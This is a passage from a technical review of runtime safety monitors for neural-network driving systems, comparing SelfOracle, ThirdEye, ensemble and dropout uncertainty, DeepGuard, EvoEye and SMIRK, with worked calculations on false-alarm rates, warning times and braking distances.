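The physical car also produced large errors that did no harm, in four of Autumn's 18 normal stretches and five of Chauffeur's. Stocco and colleagues examined Autumn's cases. In one, the human driver had come out of a bend too fast and was correcting on the straight, where the network sensibly steered straight. In another, the human steered moderately through a right-hand bend, while the network steered as far right as it could. In a third, the network began to turn left a few frames before the human did. All three count as errors because the "correct" angle is whatever one driver did. A supervisor that flagged all such errors would interrupt the car unnecessarily.

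### From the simulator to a physical car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used the same model car in an earlier study, *Mind the Gap!*, to test whether simulated failures predict physical ones. They ran three steering networks for 642 laps, half in the simulator and half on the real track, under 19 kinds of image corruption and several adversarial attacks.

In normal driving, the simulated and physical cars had statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles, but their distributions of position on the road differed. The physical car drove less smoothly and corrected its course more often. The researchers suggest that noisier images are one reason and the delay between a prediction and the movement of the wheels is another. If the delay is a cause, part of a driving failure can arise after the network has made its prediction, where a supervisor that checks only predictions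 can't detect it. The evidence is indirect, though, because the two cars used separately trained networks, and two drives can have the same distribution of steering angles even if the angles occur at different moments.

With corrupted images, the outcome was equally severe on the physical car and in the simulator for 165 of 285 combinations of network, corruption and strength (58%). It was worse on the physical car in 76 combinations and worse in the simulator in 44. The adversarial attacks were never more harmful on the physical car than in the simulator.

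The networks' uncertainty, measured by Monte Carlo dropout, was generally higher on the physical car than in the simulator, so a threshold tuned in the simulator would probably raise more false alarms on the road.

### Are the uncertain errors the dangerous ones?

Even if most failures start with wrong predictions, a supervisor helps only if the network is uncertain when it makes those predictions. *Mind the Gap!* provides some evidence that it is. The physical car left the road in 25 of the 86 test conditions that the simulated car handled without a failure. Stocco and colleagues divided these 86 conditions by the network's uncertainty in the simulator, using the median of all simulated runs as the threshold. The physical car failed in 21 of the 42 conditions above the threshold and in four of the other 44. Uncertainty thus identified conditions in which the car was close to failing. But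 the score was an average over a lap, so it doesn't show that uncertainty rose at the moment of the dangerous error, and half of the flagged conditions led to no physical failure.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, approached the question by comparing networks. They drove 82 variants of TransFuser, a network that combines camera and laser-scanner data, along 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. They then looked for a measure on stored data that would predict this score. Their own measure weights the error on each image by the network's uncertainty about it:

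$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\gamma}\, \text{error}_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the variance of repeated Monte Carlo dropout predictions, and $\gamma$ sets how much it counts. The final measure is a tuned combination of several such errors. Its absolute correlation with the driving score was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. Replacing dropout with an ensemble raised it to 0.80. Errors on images with uncertain predictions therefore seem to matter more than other errors.

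One objection is that the team created some of the variants by leaving dropout on while the car drove, which could make a network both more uncertain and a worse driver. They partly answered this by taking all the uncertainty weights from one fixed network, and the correlation was still 0.67 or 0.73, depending on the network. The gain from weighting was less consistent outside the simulator. Uncertainty weighting gave the best correlations on short test scenes with small vehicles, but the unweighted error predicted the driving score better on longer outdoor routes.

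A correlation across networks is only weak evidence that a supervisor would make driving safer. The correlation of 0.69 accounts for just under half of the variation in driving scores. Aich and colleagues also did not count how many crashes began with an error the network was confident about, and those are the errors a supervisor would let through.

### Newer planners

Many current systems predict a path for the next few seconds instead of a steering angle. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for such planners in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. Across seven planners, the distance between the predicted path and the human driver's had no significant rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score (−0.36). Across eight, a combined measure from the NAVSIM benchmark, which scores collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort on recorded scenes,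 had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. How well errors predict driving evidently depends heavily on how they are measured, although eight planners are a small sample.

The collision part of that measure correlated only weakly with the driving score (0.45), while progress along the route reached 0.83. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, and with so little variation, the weak correlation doesn't show that collisions are unimportant. SafeDrive had the best safety scores on stored data but came only fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the scoring rules used for these results count slow driving separately, and SafeDrive made more progress on the stored scenes than two planners that beat it.

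*iPad* (2025), which presents another planner, even found a negative correlation between the collision measures and closed-loop driving across 20 saved versions of the network. This is probably because the other cars in a recording don't react to the planned path, so a path that would make a real driver brake or give way counts as a collision.

### Closer to a classifier

Codevilla and colleagues also sorted steering angles into three classes (left, straight and right) and counted how often a network predicted the wrong one. In their simple town, this error rate had a correlation of 0.65 with completed trips, much stronger than that of squared error. On the longer, busier routes used by Aich and colleagues, its correlation with the driving score was only 0.22.

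Codevilla's team used real dashboard videos to test networks that chose whether to accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. The weakest network was right 78.0% of the time and the strongest 83.3%, but in turns their accuracy was only 32.4% and 50.7%. Turns are a small part of most drives, so a supervisor could raise accuracy over all accepted images without removing most of the errors in turns. The test used only stored videos, so it doesn't show how any of the networks would have driven.

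Detecting objects is closer to classifying signs than steering is. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) studied cars that share sensor data by radio and connected their detection systems to a simulated car. Detection performance was on average 15.4% lower in drives with a violation than in drives without one, and violations became more likely as detection errors increased. This link does not prove that the errors caused the violations, because difficult scenes could cause both.

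The type of error matters as well as the number. Missing an object can force the car to brake hard at the last moment, and detecting one that isn't there can make it brake unnecessarily. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes rating each error by how hard the car would have to brake or swerve to avoid a collision. It also notes that in closed loop a car can compensate for an error by replanning. Plain accuracy doesn't account for the braking or swerving an error would require, or for the car's ability to recover from it.

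Class errors also combine differently from steering errors. Two misread signs don't add up to a larger mistake, and the planning software can compare several readings of the same sign before it changes the speed. If each reading were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of five readings would be wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if a sticker on the sign causes the error, all five readings may be wrong together, and voting won't correct them. None of these studies traced a sign classifier's errors through such planning software to a crash.

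### How many alarms a driver would get

Even a supervisor that catches the dangerous errors may interrupt the car too often. Weiss and Tonella's strictest limit on false alarms was 1% of correct predictions. Suppose a camera delivers 15 images a second and nearly all predictions are correct. Then the expected number of false alarms is

$$15 \times 60 \times 0.01 = 9 \text{ per minute}$$

or 540 an hour. For one false alarm an hour, the rate per image would have to be about 0.002%. At the rate of about 4% that the same threshold gave on corrupted ImageNet photographs, there would be 36 a minute.

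False alarms come in runs because consecutive images are nearly identical. At 30 km/h the car moves only 56 centimetres between two images, and a low sun or a dirty lens affects hundreds in a row. If the images were independent, the average of nine rejected images a minute would mean about nine separate interruptions, spread at random over the minute. With the same average but a typical run of 30 images, the driver experiences one two-second interruption about every three minutes. The frequency also varies with conditions, so there might be no interruptions for an hour on a clear day and almost no break between them on a wet evening.

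Raising an alarm only after three rejections in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every 18 hours if the images were independent. The real benefit is much smaller, because wrongly rejecting a run of 30 similar images still triggers an alarm. The rule also delays every justified alarm by two images. The number of interruptions per hour depends on how the rejections cluster, so it has to be measured on continuous drives, not inferred from a false-alarm rate on separate photographs.

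## Uncertainty monitors tested in simulated driving

A car's camera produces long runs of similar images, so a driving monitor has to turn a stream of scores into a limited number of alarms. Researchers have mostly tested such monitors in the Udacity simulator, a free program in which a neural network steers a car around a closed track. The tests measure how often an alarm comes before the car crashes or leaves the road. Only DeepGuard's alarms had any effect on the car.

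### From image scores to an alarm

The monitors combine the scores from a short stretch of driving, called a window, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of a single odd image, while taking the maximum lets one high score trigger an alarm. For example, if five images score 0.03, 0.04, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.03 and the threshold is 0.065, the average of 0.046 raises no alarm, but the maximum of 0.09 does.

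The threshold has to come from scores combined in the same way. Suppose 1% of single images in normal driving score above some value. If the images were independent, the maximum score in a window of 15 images would exceed that value in 14% of windows.

Weiss and Tonella set their thresholds from correct predictions, but a steering angle has no clear line between correct and wrong. Driving monitors therefore use all the scores from normal driving. The usual method fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, with the density

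$$f(x) = \frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\, x^{\alpha-1} e^{-\beta x}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the shape of the curve, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which makes the total probability 1. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution and $\epsilon$ the acceptable false-alarm rate, the threshold is $\theta = F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$. In one published example, $\alpha$ is 15 and $\beta$ is 392, which gives an average score of 0.038 and a threshold of 0.056 for a 5% false-alarm rate or 0.065 for 1%.

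A fitted curve can also give a threshold for a rate of one in 100,000, even though 1,000 recorded windows are too few to measure such a rate directly. But the threshold is only reliable if the curve is accurate far out in its tail, where there is little or no data to check it.

### SelfOracle: how familiar the image looks

The Gamma example comes from SelfOracle, a monitor described in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019). It is built around an autoencoder trained on camera images from normal, sunny driving. Its score is the reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the pixels of an image and its reconstruction, averaged over the most recent images. SelfOracle uses nothing from the steering network, so it can run beside any network without changes.

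They tested it with three steering networks on three tracks, in sunshine and in seven combinations of darkness, rain, snow and fog. Each of the 72 runs lasted two laps at up to 30 miles an hour. An alarm counted as correct only if it fell in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. These are the totals for a variational autoencoder, one of the two best versions:

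| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, sunny driving | False alarms, altered conditions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

Precision is the share of alarms that preceded a failure. The paper's introduction reports the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the results table gives 4.6% for that setting. With three-second windows, 4.6% is about 55 false alarms an hour in good weather. The stricter setting would reduce false alarms to two or three an hour, but it misses 44% of the failures.

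Predictions were almost as good six seconds before a failure as they were closer to it. Stocco and Calzana warn that the test design may explain this, because the simulated weather was already abnormal long before the car failed. SelfOracle may therefore have been detecting snow and darkness more than an approaching failure.

### ThirdEye: where the network's attention goes

A car can leave the road even when its camera images are familiar. In one run, a badly trained network drove straight on at a right-hand bend in full sunshine. SelfOracle's reconstruction error rose above the threshold only once the car was off the track, because the earlier images looked normal. Another monitor, ThirdEye, raised an alarm a few seconds before the car left the road.

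*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) used attention maps, which show how strongly a small change in each pixel would alter the predicted steering angle. In normal driving, the highest values lie mostly along the edges of the lane, but before a failure they may scatter into the background. The researchers tried three ways to turn a map into a score: its average value, its change from one image to the next, and the error of an autoencoder that reconstructs the map.

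The test recordings contained 349 failures. About a third came from bad weather and the rest from 20 "mutants", networks that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for instance by training them on mislabelled data. The table shows how the window affects precision and recall (the share of failures that an alarm preceded). ThirdEye's score here is the change between maps. Both monitors had a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

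| Monitor | Average over the window | Maximum over the window |
|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | precision 38%, recall 67% | precision 44%, recall 99% |
| SelfOracle | precision 18%, recall 61% | precision 31%, recall 86% |

The maximum worked better for both monitors, which suggests that the useful signal is often a brief spike. Later studies of these monitors also used the maximum.

### Ensembles and dropout on the same recordings

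Grewal and colleagues used the ThirdEye recordings to test whether uncertainty scores predict failures better. They counted 265 failures in three test sets:

- **Extreme weather** combines rain, snow or fog with strong changes in light.
- **Moderate weather** has 30 laps with rain, fog or snow at ten intensities each, in otherwise normal light.
- **Mutants** are the damaged networks driving in sunshine.

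The uncertainty score was the variance of the steering angles predicted by an ensemble or by Monte Carlo dropout. For each failure, the researchers checked one-second windows for an alarm one, two and three seconds before the car left the road. They assumed, based on earlier work in the same simulator, that three seconds was enough time to avoid a failure at 30 miles an hour. The car covers about 40 metres in that time.

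They combined precision $P$ and recall $R$ into an F3 score:

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P\,R}{9\,P + R}$$

This score penalises missed failures much more than false alarms. A monitor with 50% precision and 100% recall scores 0.91, while one with 100% precision and 50% recall scores 0.53. The table gives averages over the three test sets and the three warning times.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
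| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 79% | 96% | 92% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76% |
| Dropout, 64 runs | 36% | 89% | 73% |
| Dropout, 128 runs | 36% | 88% | 74% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% |

Ensembles were clearly the best monitors in this comparison. Dropout caught nearly as many failures but raised about 1.7 false alarms for each correct one, and extra runs did not help. ThirdEye took roughly a hundred times as long per image as an ensemble because it computes an attention map for each one.

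The averages hide large differences between the test sets. Each cell below gives precision and then recall, averaged over the three warning times.

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 42%, 100% | 91%, 89% | 100%, 92% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 42%, 100% | 96%, 92% | 100%, 95% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100%, 100% | 91%, 90% | 98%, 93% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 22%, 96% | 26%, 83% | 63%, 95% |
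| SelfOracle | 72%, 95% | 44%, 84% | 65%, 57% |
| ThirdEye | 19%, 94% | 12%, 75% | 43%, 95% |

The ensembles of five and ten, which a car could run more easily, raised more false alarms than correct ones on the extreme-weather set. SelfOracle did well on that set but missed 43% of the failures caused by mutants, as expected of a monitor that checks only whether an image is familiar.

Recall also depends on how early the alarm has to come. These are the recall figures for moderate weather:

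| Monitor | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 70% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 98% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 100% | 86% | 63% |
| SelfOracle | 98% | 91% | 62% |
| ThirdEye | 87% | 75% | 62% |

The largest ensemble gave no alarm three seconds before 30% of the failures in milder weather, but its recall in extreme weather stayed at 100% throughout.

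### What counted as a false alarm

The precision figures depend on which alarms the researchers counted as false. Stocco and Calzana counted alarms in rain or snow as false if the car drove safely, which is one reason SelfOracle's precision was only 28% in their study. Stocco and colleagues counted false alarms only in sunny runs with an undamaged network, as did Grewal and colleagues. In their tests, an alarm in unusual conditions counted as neither correct nor false if the car drove safely.

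Under that rule, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the weather wasn't sunny would get perfect precision and recall on both weather sets. The 50-network ensemble got the same result in extreme weather, with 100% on both measures at every warning time. Its falling recall in moderate weather is more encouraging, because a pure weather detector would do equally well at all three distances. The ensemble's uncertainty score apparently rose as the car got closer to failing.

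An alarm in heavy snow may be justified even if the car stayed on the road, because a cautious driver might have wanted the warning. But a monitor that stops the car in every shower is of little use, and one can't tell from these precision figures whether a monitor does this.

Even the evidence from sunny conditions is limited. Grewal and colleagues describe one normal lap for each test set, and they used these laps to set the thresholds and apparently also to count the false alarms. The 50-network ensemble may have raised no false alarms on them. Its precision falls below 100% only when the window is moved back to three seconds before a failure, and moving the window can't create an alarm on a sunny lap. More likely, precision dropped because some runs had no alarm in that window and were included in the average with a precision of zero.

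A monitor that raises no false alarms in three laps could still raise many an hour. If the laps contained 900 independent one-second windows, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.33%, or 12 false alarms an hour, at 95% confidence. Using the same laps to set the threshold weakens the evidence further.

Precision also depends on how often the car fails. Suppose a monitor gives 94 correct alarms and 6 false ones in a test where the car fails often. If a better car drives 100 times as far between failures, the same monitor gives 600 false alarms for every 94 correct ones, and its precision drops from 94% to 14%.

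Grewal and colleagues reported each monitor at the threshold that gave it the best F3 score on these same failures. This probably inflates the ensembles' scores only slightly, because they did well at every threshold tried. Other evaluation choices mattered more. In the ThirdEye experiments, ThirdEye beat SelfOracle on precision (44% against 31%) and recall (99% against 86%). In the later study, which matched the windows to each recording's actual frame rate and changed SelfOracle's threshold, ThirdEye's precision fell to 24% while SelfOracle's rose to 60%, and SelfOracle had the higher F3 score.

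### Whose uncertainty the monitor measured

An ensemble needs several networks and dropout needs extra layers, so Grewal and colleagues had to train new steering networks. They then computed the uncertainty scores on the existing recordings, in which other networks had steered the car, so the 265 failures were made by those other networks and not by the new ones used to predict them.

This matters most for the mutants. The ensembles consisted of healthy networks, so their variance couldn't reflect what was wrong inside a damaged one. The healthy networks more likely disagreed because the damaged network had steered the car into an odd position, such as close to the edge of the road, and the camera image showed it. Their disagreement may still give a useful alarm, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that such scores capture a faulty network's internal uncertainty. Stocco and colleagues,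 by contrast, computed their attention maps from the mutants themselves.

A car steered by the ensemble would fail in different places, and perhaps less often. Its remaining failures would include cases where all the networks make the same mistake, which can't be detected from the variance between their outputs. Counting these cases would require letting the ensemble drive and recording its failures.

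### DeepGuard: acting on the alarm

An alarm before a recorded failure can't show that anyone could have prevented the failure. Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021), in *DeepGuard*, went a step further and connected a monitor much like SelfOracle to the simulated car. The response depends on the reconstruction error:

| Reconstruction error | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.050 to 0.055 | Wait for the disturbance to pass |
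| 0.055 to 0.059 | Warn the driver that the car may leave its lane |
| 0.059 to 0.069 | Also reduce speed |
| 0.069 or more | Also brake to a stop and hand control to the driver |

The results include the share of failures that the monitor predicted and the share of those predicted failures that the responses prevented. Multiplying the two gives the share of all failures prevented. The figures are for the best autoencoder with each steering network.

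| Steering network | Predicted | Prevented, of those predicted | Prevented, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 94% | 91% | 85% |
| DAVE-2 | 84% | 88% | 74% |
| Epoch | 80% | 89% | 71% |

These results are the most direct evidence in this line of work that an alarm can keep a car on the road, but they are hard to interpret. Once a car has braked, nobody can tell whether it would have crashed, and Hussain and colleagues don't describe matching runs with the responses switched off. Stopping is also always safe on an empty track. Across the three networks, the monitor gave 963 false alarms and 511 correct ones in altered conditions, and the paper doesn't report how many needless stops followed.

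Hussain's team also concludes that DeepGuard predicts failures better than SelfOracle, but they compared SelfOracle's figures from the original paper with results from their own recordings and newly trained steering networks. DeepGuard's task was also easier because it didn't have to raise its alarm four seconds ahead.

### A planner's internal features against its visible outputs

ThirdEye and the uncertainty monitors need access to the network's internals or changes to its design. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, September 2026) examined whether internal access helps. The study used VAD, a network that plans the car's path for the next three seconds from camera images. It counted a plan as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path.

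They trained small neural networks to predict these failures. One received 512 internal features from VAD's planning stage. Another received 24 numbers visible from outside VAD: the car's own motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. The table gives the AUROC on 5,119 test images for three definitions of failure.

| Failure | Internal features | Visible data | Both |
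|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 metres from the human's path | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planned path touches the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Plan deviates by more than 2 metres or hits another road user | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |

The monitor using internal features predicted failures well, but the one using visible data did better, and adding internal features to the visible data brought no measurable gain. The 2-metre comparison is partly circular, because the planned path is both a monitor input and part of the definition of failure. The road-edge test gave the same result and is a stricter check, because the visible data doesn't include where the road ends. For plans that came within a metre of another road user, both monitors scored only about 0.70.

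A different baseline could easily have reversed the conclusion. For the failure in the last row of the table, the internal features scored higher than motion and command alone (0.753) and path and command alone (0.815). Only the full set of visible data scored higher than the internal features.

Advani and colleagues also scored how unusual VAD's image features were compared with those from training. This method, which is similar to SelfOracle's, had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance. A second version, which used VAD's internal bird's-eye view of the scene, reached 0.526. On these ordinary recorded drives, without simulated snow or darkness, measuring unfamiliarity barely helped to find bad plans. It worked better for a different network that draws lane maps, with an AUROC of up to 0.729.

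The results suggest that when supervising a single network, it is worth trying a simple monitor of the network's outputs and the car's motion before monitoring its internal states. Unlike SelfOracle and ensemble variance, such a monitor needs labelled failures to learn from. The audit used only stored drives and didn't test ensembles or dropout, so it leaves open whether their variance would add anything to the output and motion data.

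### EvoEye: signals from the whole driving system

Many cars use separate modules to detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the vehicle. A poor plan can cause a collision even when the car detects every object correctly. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (July 2026) presented a monitor that combines the outputs of all four modules over the last ten time steps to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. They tested it with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator.

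The tests covered a motorway where other vehicles cut in and a junction with crossing traffic. The researchers compared the monitor with SelfOracle and with two rule-based methods. One estimates the time to collision from the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and the other, RSS, checks whether the car keeps a safe distance. The table shows the share of dangerous images that each method flagged at the same target false-alarm rate per image. An image counts as dangerous if it falls within three seconds of a collision.

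| Monitor | Motorway, 5% false alarms | Motorway, 1% | Junction, 5% | Junction, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23% | 0% | 22% | 2% |
| RSS | 32% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 8% | 53% | 24% |
| EvoEye, before refinement | 47% | 18% | 76% | 54% |

EvoEye's alarms also came earlier. With a 5% target and three consecutive flagged images required for an alarm, its average warning time was 2.3 seconds on the motorway and 2.5 seconds at the junction, against 1.1 and 1.7 seconds for SelfOracle. SelfOracle detected more of the motorway collisions when a single flagged image was enough for an alarm (97%, against 81% for EvoEye), but fewer when ten in a row were required (12%, against 35%).

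EvoEye had an advantage besides its extra signals, because it learned from recorded collisions in the same two scenarios, while SelfOracle learned only what normal images look like. A fairer test of combining modules is to train EvoEye on one module at a time:

| Signals used | AUROC, motorway | AUROC, junction |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.826 | 0.957 |
| Predicted movements | 0.786 | 0.960 |
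| Planned path | 0.842 | 0.937 |
| Control commands | 0.797 | 0.932 |
| All four | 0.872 | 0.965 |

Combining all four modules gave the best ranking in both scenarios, but at the junction it was only slightly better than using a single module. On the motorway, most of the full monitor's alarms were still false, with a precision of 20% at the 5% target.

EvoEye is named after a further step, in which the researchers search the simulator for situations the monitor misjudges and retrain it on them. Five rounds raised the share of dangerous motorway images it flagged from 47% to 54%, still at the 5% target. Extra situations chosen at random raised it to 51%, so part of the benefit came from having more data. At the junction, the search raised the share only from 76% to 78%.

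Cheng and colleagues caution that three seconds may not be enough time to intervene, depending on speed, brakes and road conditions. Their results also show that a supervisor that checks only an object detector's uncertainty can miss a planned path that cuts too close to a correctly detected car, because it has no information about the path. EvoEye's monitor receives the path but no ensemble or dropout score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector's uncertainty would have improved its warnings.

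## What the vehicle does after an alarm

After an alarm, the driver or another part of the software has to respond, because the alarm alone doesn't change the car's speed or path. Each response takes time and can create a danger of its own. The table compares five responses for a car at 30 mph whose camera delivers 15 images a second.

| Response | Time it takes | Danger it can create |
|---|---|---|
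| Skip the image and keep the last accepted prediction | 0.07 seconds per image | The old prediction goes out of date |
| Rely on another sensor | Very little, if the sensor is already running | The sensor may lack the information (radar can't read a speed limit) |
| Slow down | A second or two | A car behind may be too close |
| Stop | More than two seconds on a dry road | A rear-end collision, or a stationary car in a traffic lane |
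| Hand over to the driver | As long as the driver needs to look up, understand and act | The driver may be too slow or do the wrong thing |

Skipping images works only for isolated rejections, but false alarms tend to come in runs. During a run of 30 images, the car travels 27 metres using an outdated prediction.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tests a separate safety layer in the CARLA simulator. The researchers hid an obstacle in the car's lane from the learned driving software. The car crashed in every run without the safety layer, but when the layer was active, it braked for the obstacle. Each run ended once the car had stopped, so the test did not cover how the car would start moving again.

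Needless braking risks a rear-end collision, which Hussain and colleagues list among the main causes of traffic accidents.

### How far a three-second warning goes

At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, a car covers 40 metres in three seconds. Suppose the response begins after $t_r$ seconds and the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate $a$. From a speed $v$, the car needs a distance of

$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

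to stop. A warning $T$ seconds ahead is early enough if that distance is at most $vT$, which simplifies to

$$t_r + \frac{v}{2a} \le T$$

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), which tests braking in simulated traffic, uses a deceleration of 6 m/s² and an allowance of 0.4 seconds to decide which collisions braking could have prevented. The first row below uses these values. The drivers' reaction times and the deceleration on snow are illustrative assumptions.

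| Who brakes, and on what road | Before braking | While braking | Total | Speed after 40 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (0.4 s), dry road | 5 m | 15 m | 20 m | Stopped |
| Attentive driver (1.5 s), dry road | 20 m | 15 m | 35 m | Stopped |
| Distracted driver (2.5 s), dry road | 34 m | 15 m | 49 m | 22 mph |
| Software (0.4 s), snow (2 m/s²) | 5 m | 45 m | 50 m | 14 mph |

Three seconds is more than enough for software on a dry road, but too short for a distracted driver. On snow, it is too short even for software. This is a problem because supervisors raise the most alarms in bad weather. A car that slows down as soon as the weather turns bad needs less distance to stop if an alarm comes later.

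The required warning time also grows with speed. At 60 mph on a dry road, software needs 2.6 seconds and the attentive driver 3.7.

Braking can't prevent some collisions. In the simulated traffic of *Check Your Blind Spots*, most collisions were either side or rear impacts or cases where the need to brake arose too late.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Supervised accuracy ignores both how dangerous each error is and what happens after a rejection. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that include them. They give each prediction a safety return $R^S$, which is higher the safer the events that follow, and a mission return $R^M$, which is higher the more the vehicle gets done. Let $f$ be the classifier alone, $(f,m)$ the classifier with a monitor, and $f^*$ a perfect classifier. Averaged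 over $n$ test inputs, the measures are

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i) - R^S_f(x_i)\right)$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^S_{f^*}(x_i) - R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i)\right)$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^M_f(x_i) - R^M_{(f,m)}(x_i)\right)$$

Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and residual hazard is what remains. Together they equal the hazard of the classifier without a monitor. Availability cost is the useful work lost.

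Guerin's team points out that reading a "30" sign as "20" is less serious than reading a stop sign as "30". In a hypothetical example, a classifier reads 1,000 signs and makes both kinds of error, with harm in arbitrary units:

| Reading | Signs | Rejected | Delivered | Harm per delivered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 940 | 60 | 880 | 0 |
| "30" read as "20" | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Stop sign read as "30" | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

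The supervisor accepts 90% of the readings and raises accuracy from 94% to 97.8%. It removes two thirds of the errors but accepts all ten misread stop signs. Total harm therefore falls only from 15 to 11, so the safety gain is 0.004 and the residual hazard is 0.011. If rejecting a correct reading loses one unit of useful work, the availability cost is 0.06.

This calculation still treats every rejection as harmless. If the car brakes sharply after each of the 100 rejections and each braking adds 0.05 units of harm, total harm rises to 16 units. The safety gain is then −0.001, so the supervisor makes the car slightly more dangerous even though it raises accuracy.

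Guerin and colleagues applied the measures to a simulated car with an emergency brake. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and a neural network had to detect the person in the camera image. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if a detected object appeared implausibly suddenly. It didn't use the network's uncertainty. The team ran the scene 53 times with smoke, sun flare and other image faults, and evaluated the monitor in two ways:

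| What the team counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors on single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On single images, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors with little downside. In the driving test, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. The loss of driving time was so large partly because, under the test's rules, the first alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Each run lasted 220 images, so even a false-alarm rate of 1% per image would stop 89% of runs if the alarms were independent. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so the test overstates the safety gain.

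A monitor for a drone choosing an emergency landing site removed 80% of the hazard when candidate sites were assessed separately, but only about a third when the assessment covered the site finally chosen. Rejecting a safe site can be dangerous if no other safe site is available.

### SMIRK: a rejection that cancels the braking

In the driving examples so far, a rejection made the car more cautious. In SMIRK, it keeps the car from braking. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe this open-source emergency-braking system, which they built for a simulator. It works in four steps:

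1. A radar detects an object ahead, and the software estimates the time to collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. A few hand-written rules also check that the detection is plausible, since pedestrians don't fly.
4. If the detection passes, the car brakes with full force.

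A human drives the car throughout, so the driver is the fallback after a rejection. The team considered two hazards that can kill, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" (braking for something that isn't a pedestrian). The driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but can do almost nothing about ghost braking, which the autoencoder is there to prevent. SelfOracle's developers treat false alarms as uncomfortable but not dangerous. That is reasonable if an alarm only turns on a warning light, but not if it triggers full braking.

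The team tested SMIRK on a simulated country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, the car braked every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hardly slowed before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before the impact. In 13 more scenarios, the object was a simple shape such as a cone or a cube, and the car never braked.

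Borg and colleagues report no runs of these scenarios without the autoencoder, so its contribution to the result is unknown. They did test the pedestrian detector with and without it on separate images. These are the results for 92,592 images of objects within 50 metres:

| | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 178 | 21 |
| Missed pedestrians | 165 | about 2,900 |

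The autoencoder removed most of the false detections but made misses about 18 times as frequent. Both error rates still met the team's requirements, which allowed a miss rate of 7% within 50 metres. The autoencoder was needed to meet the stricter limit on false detections.

Over all distances, the autoencoder added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were in images of the only simulated man in the test set, a road worker. The autoencoder had trained on three people in ordinary clothes. The road worker's clothes probably increased the reconstruction error, so SMIRK discarded correct detections as unusual. Misses rose only from 191 to 212 in an earlier test set without the road worker, so that test did not reveal the problem.

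SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single wrong rejection can prevent braking altogether. The car braked in time in all four driving scenarios with the road worker, but four scenarios are too few to rule out a failure that affects a few per cent of images.

### Driving with and without a monitor

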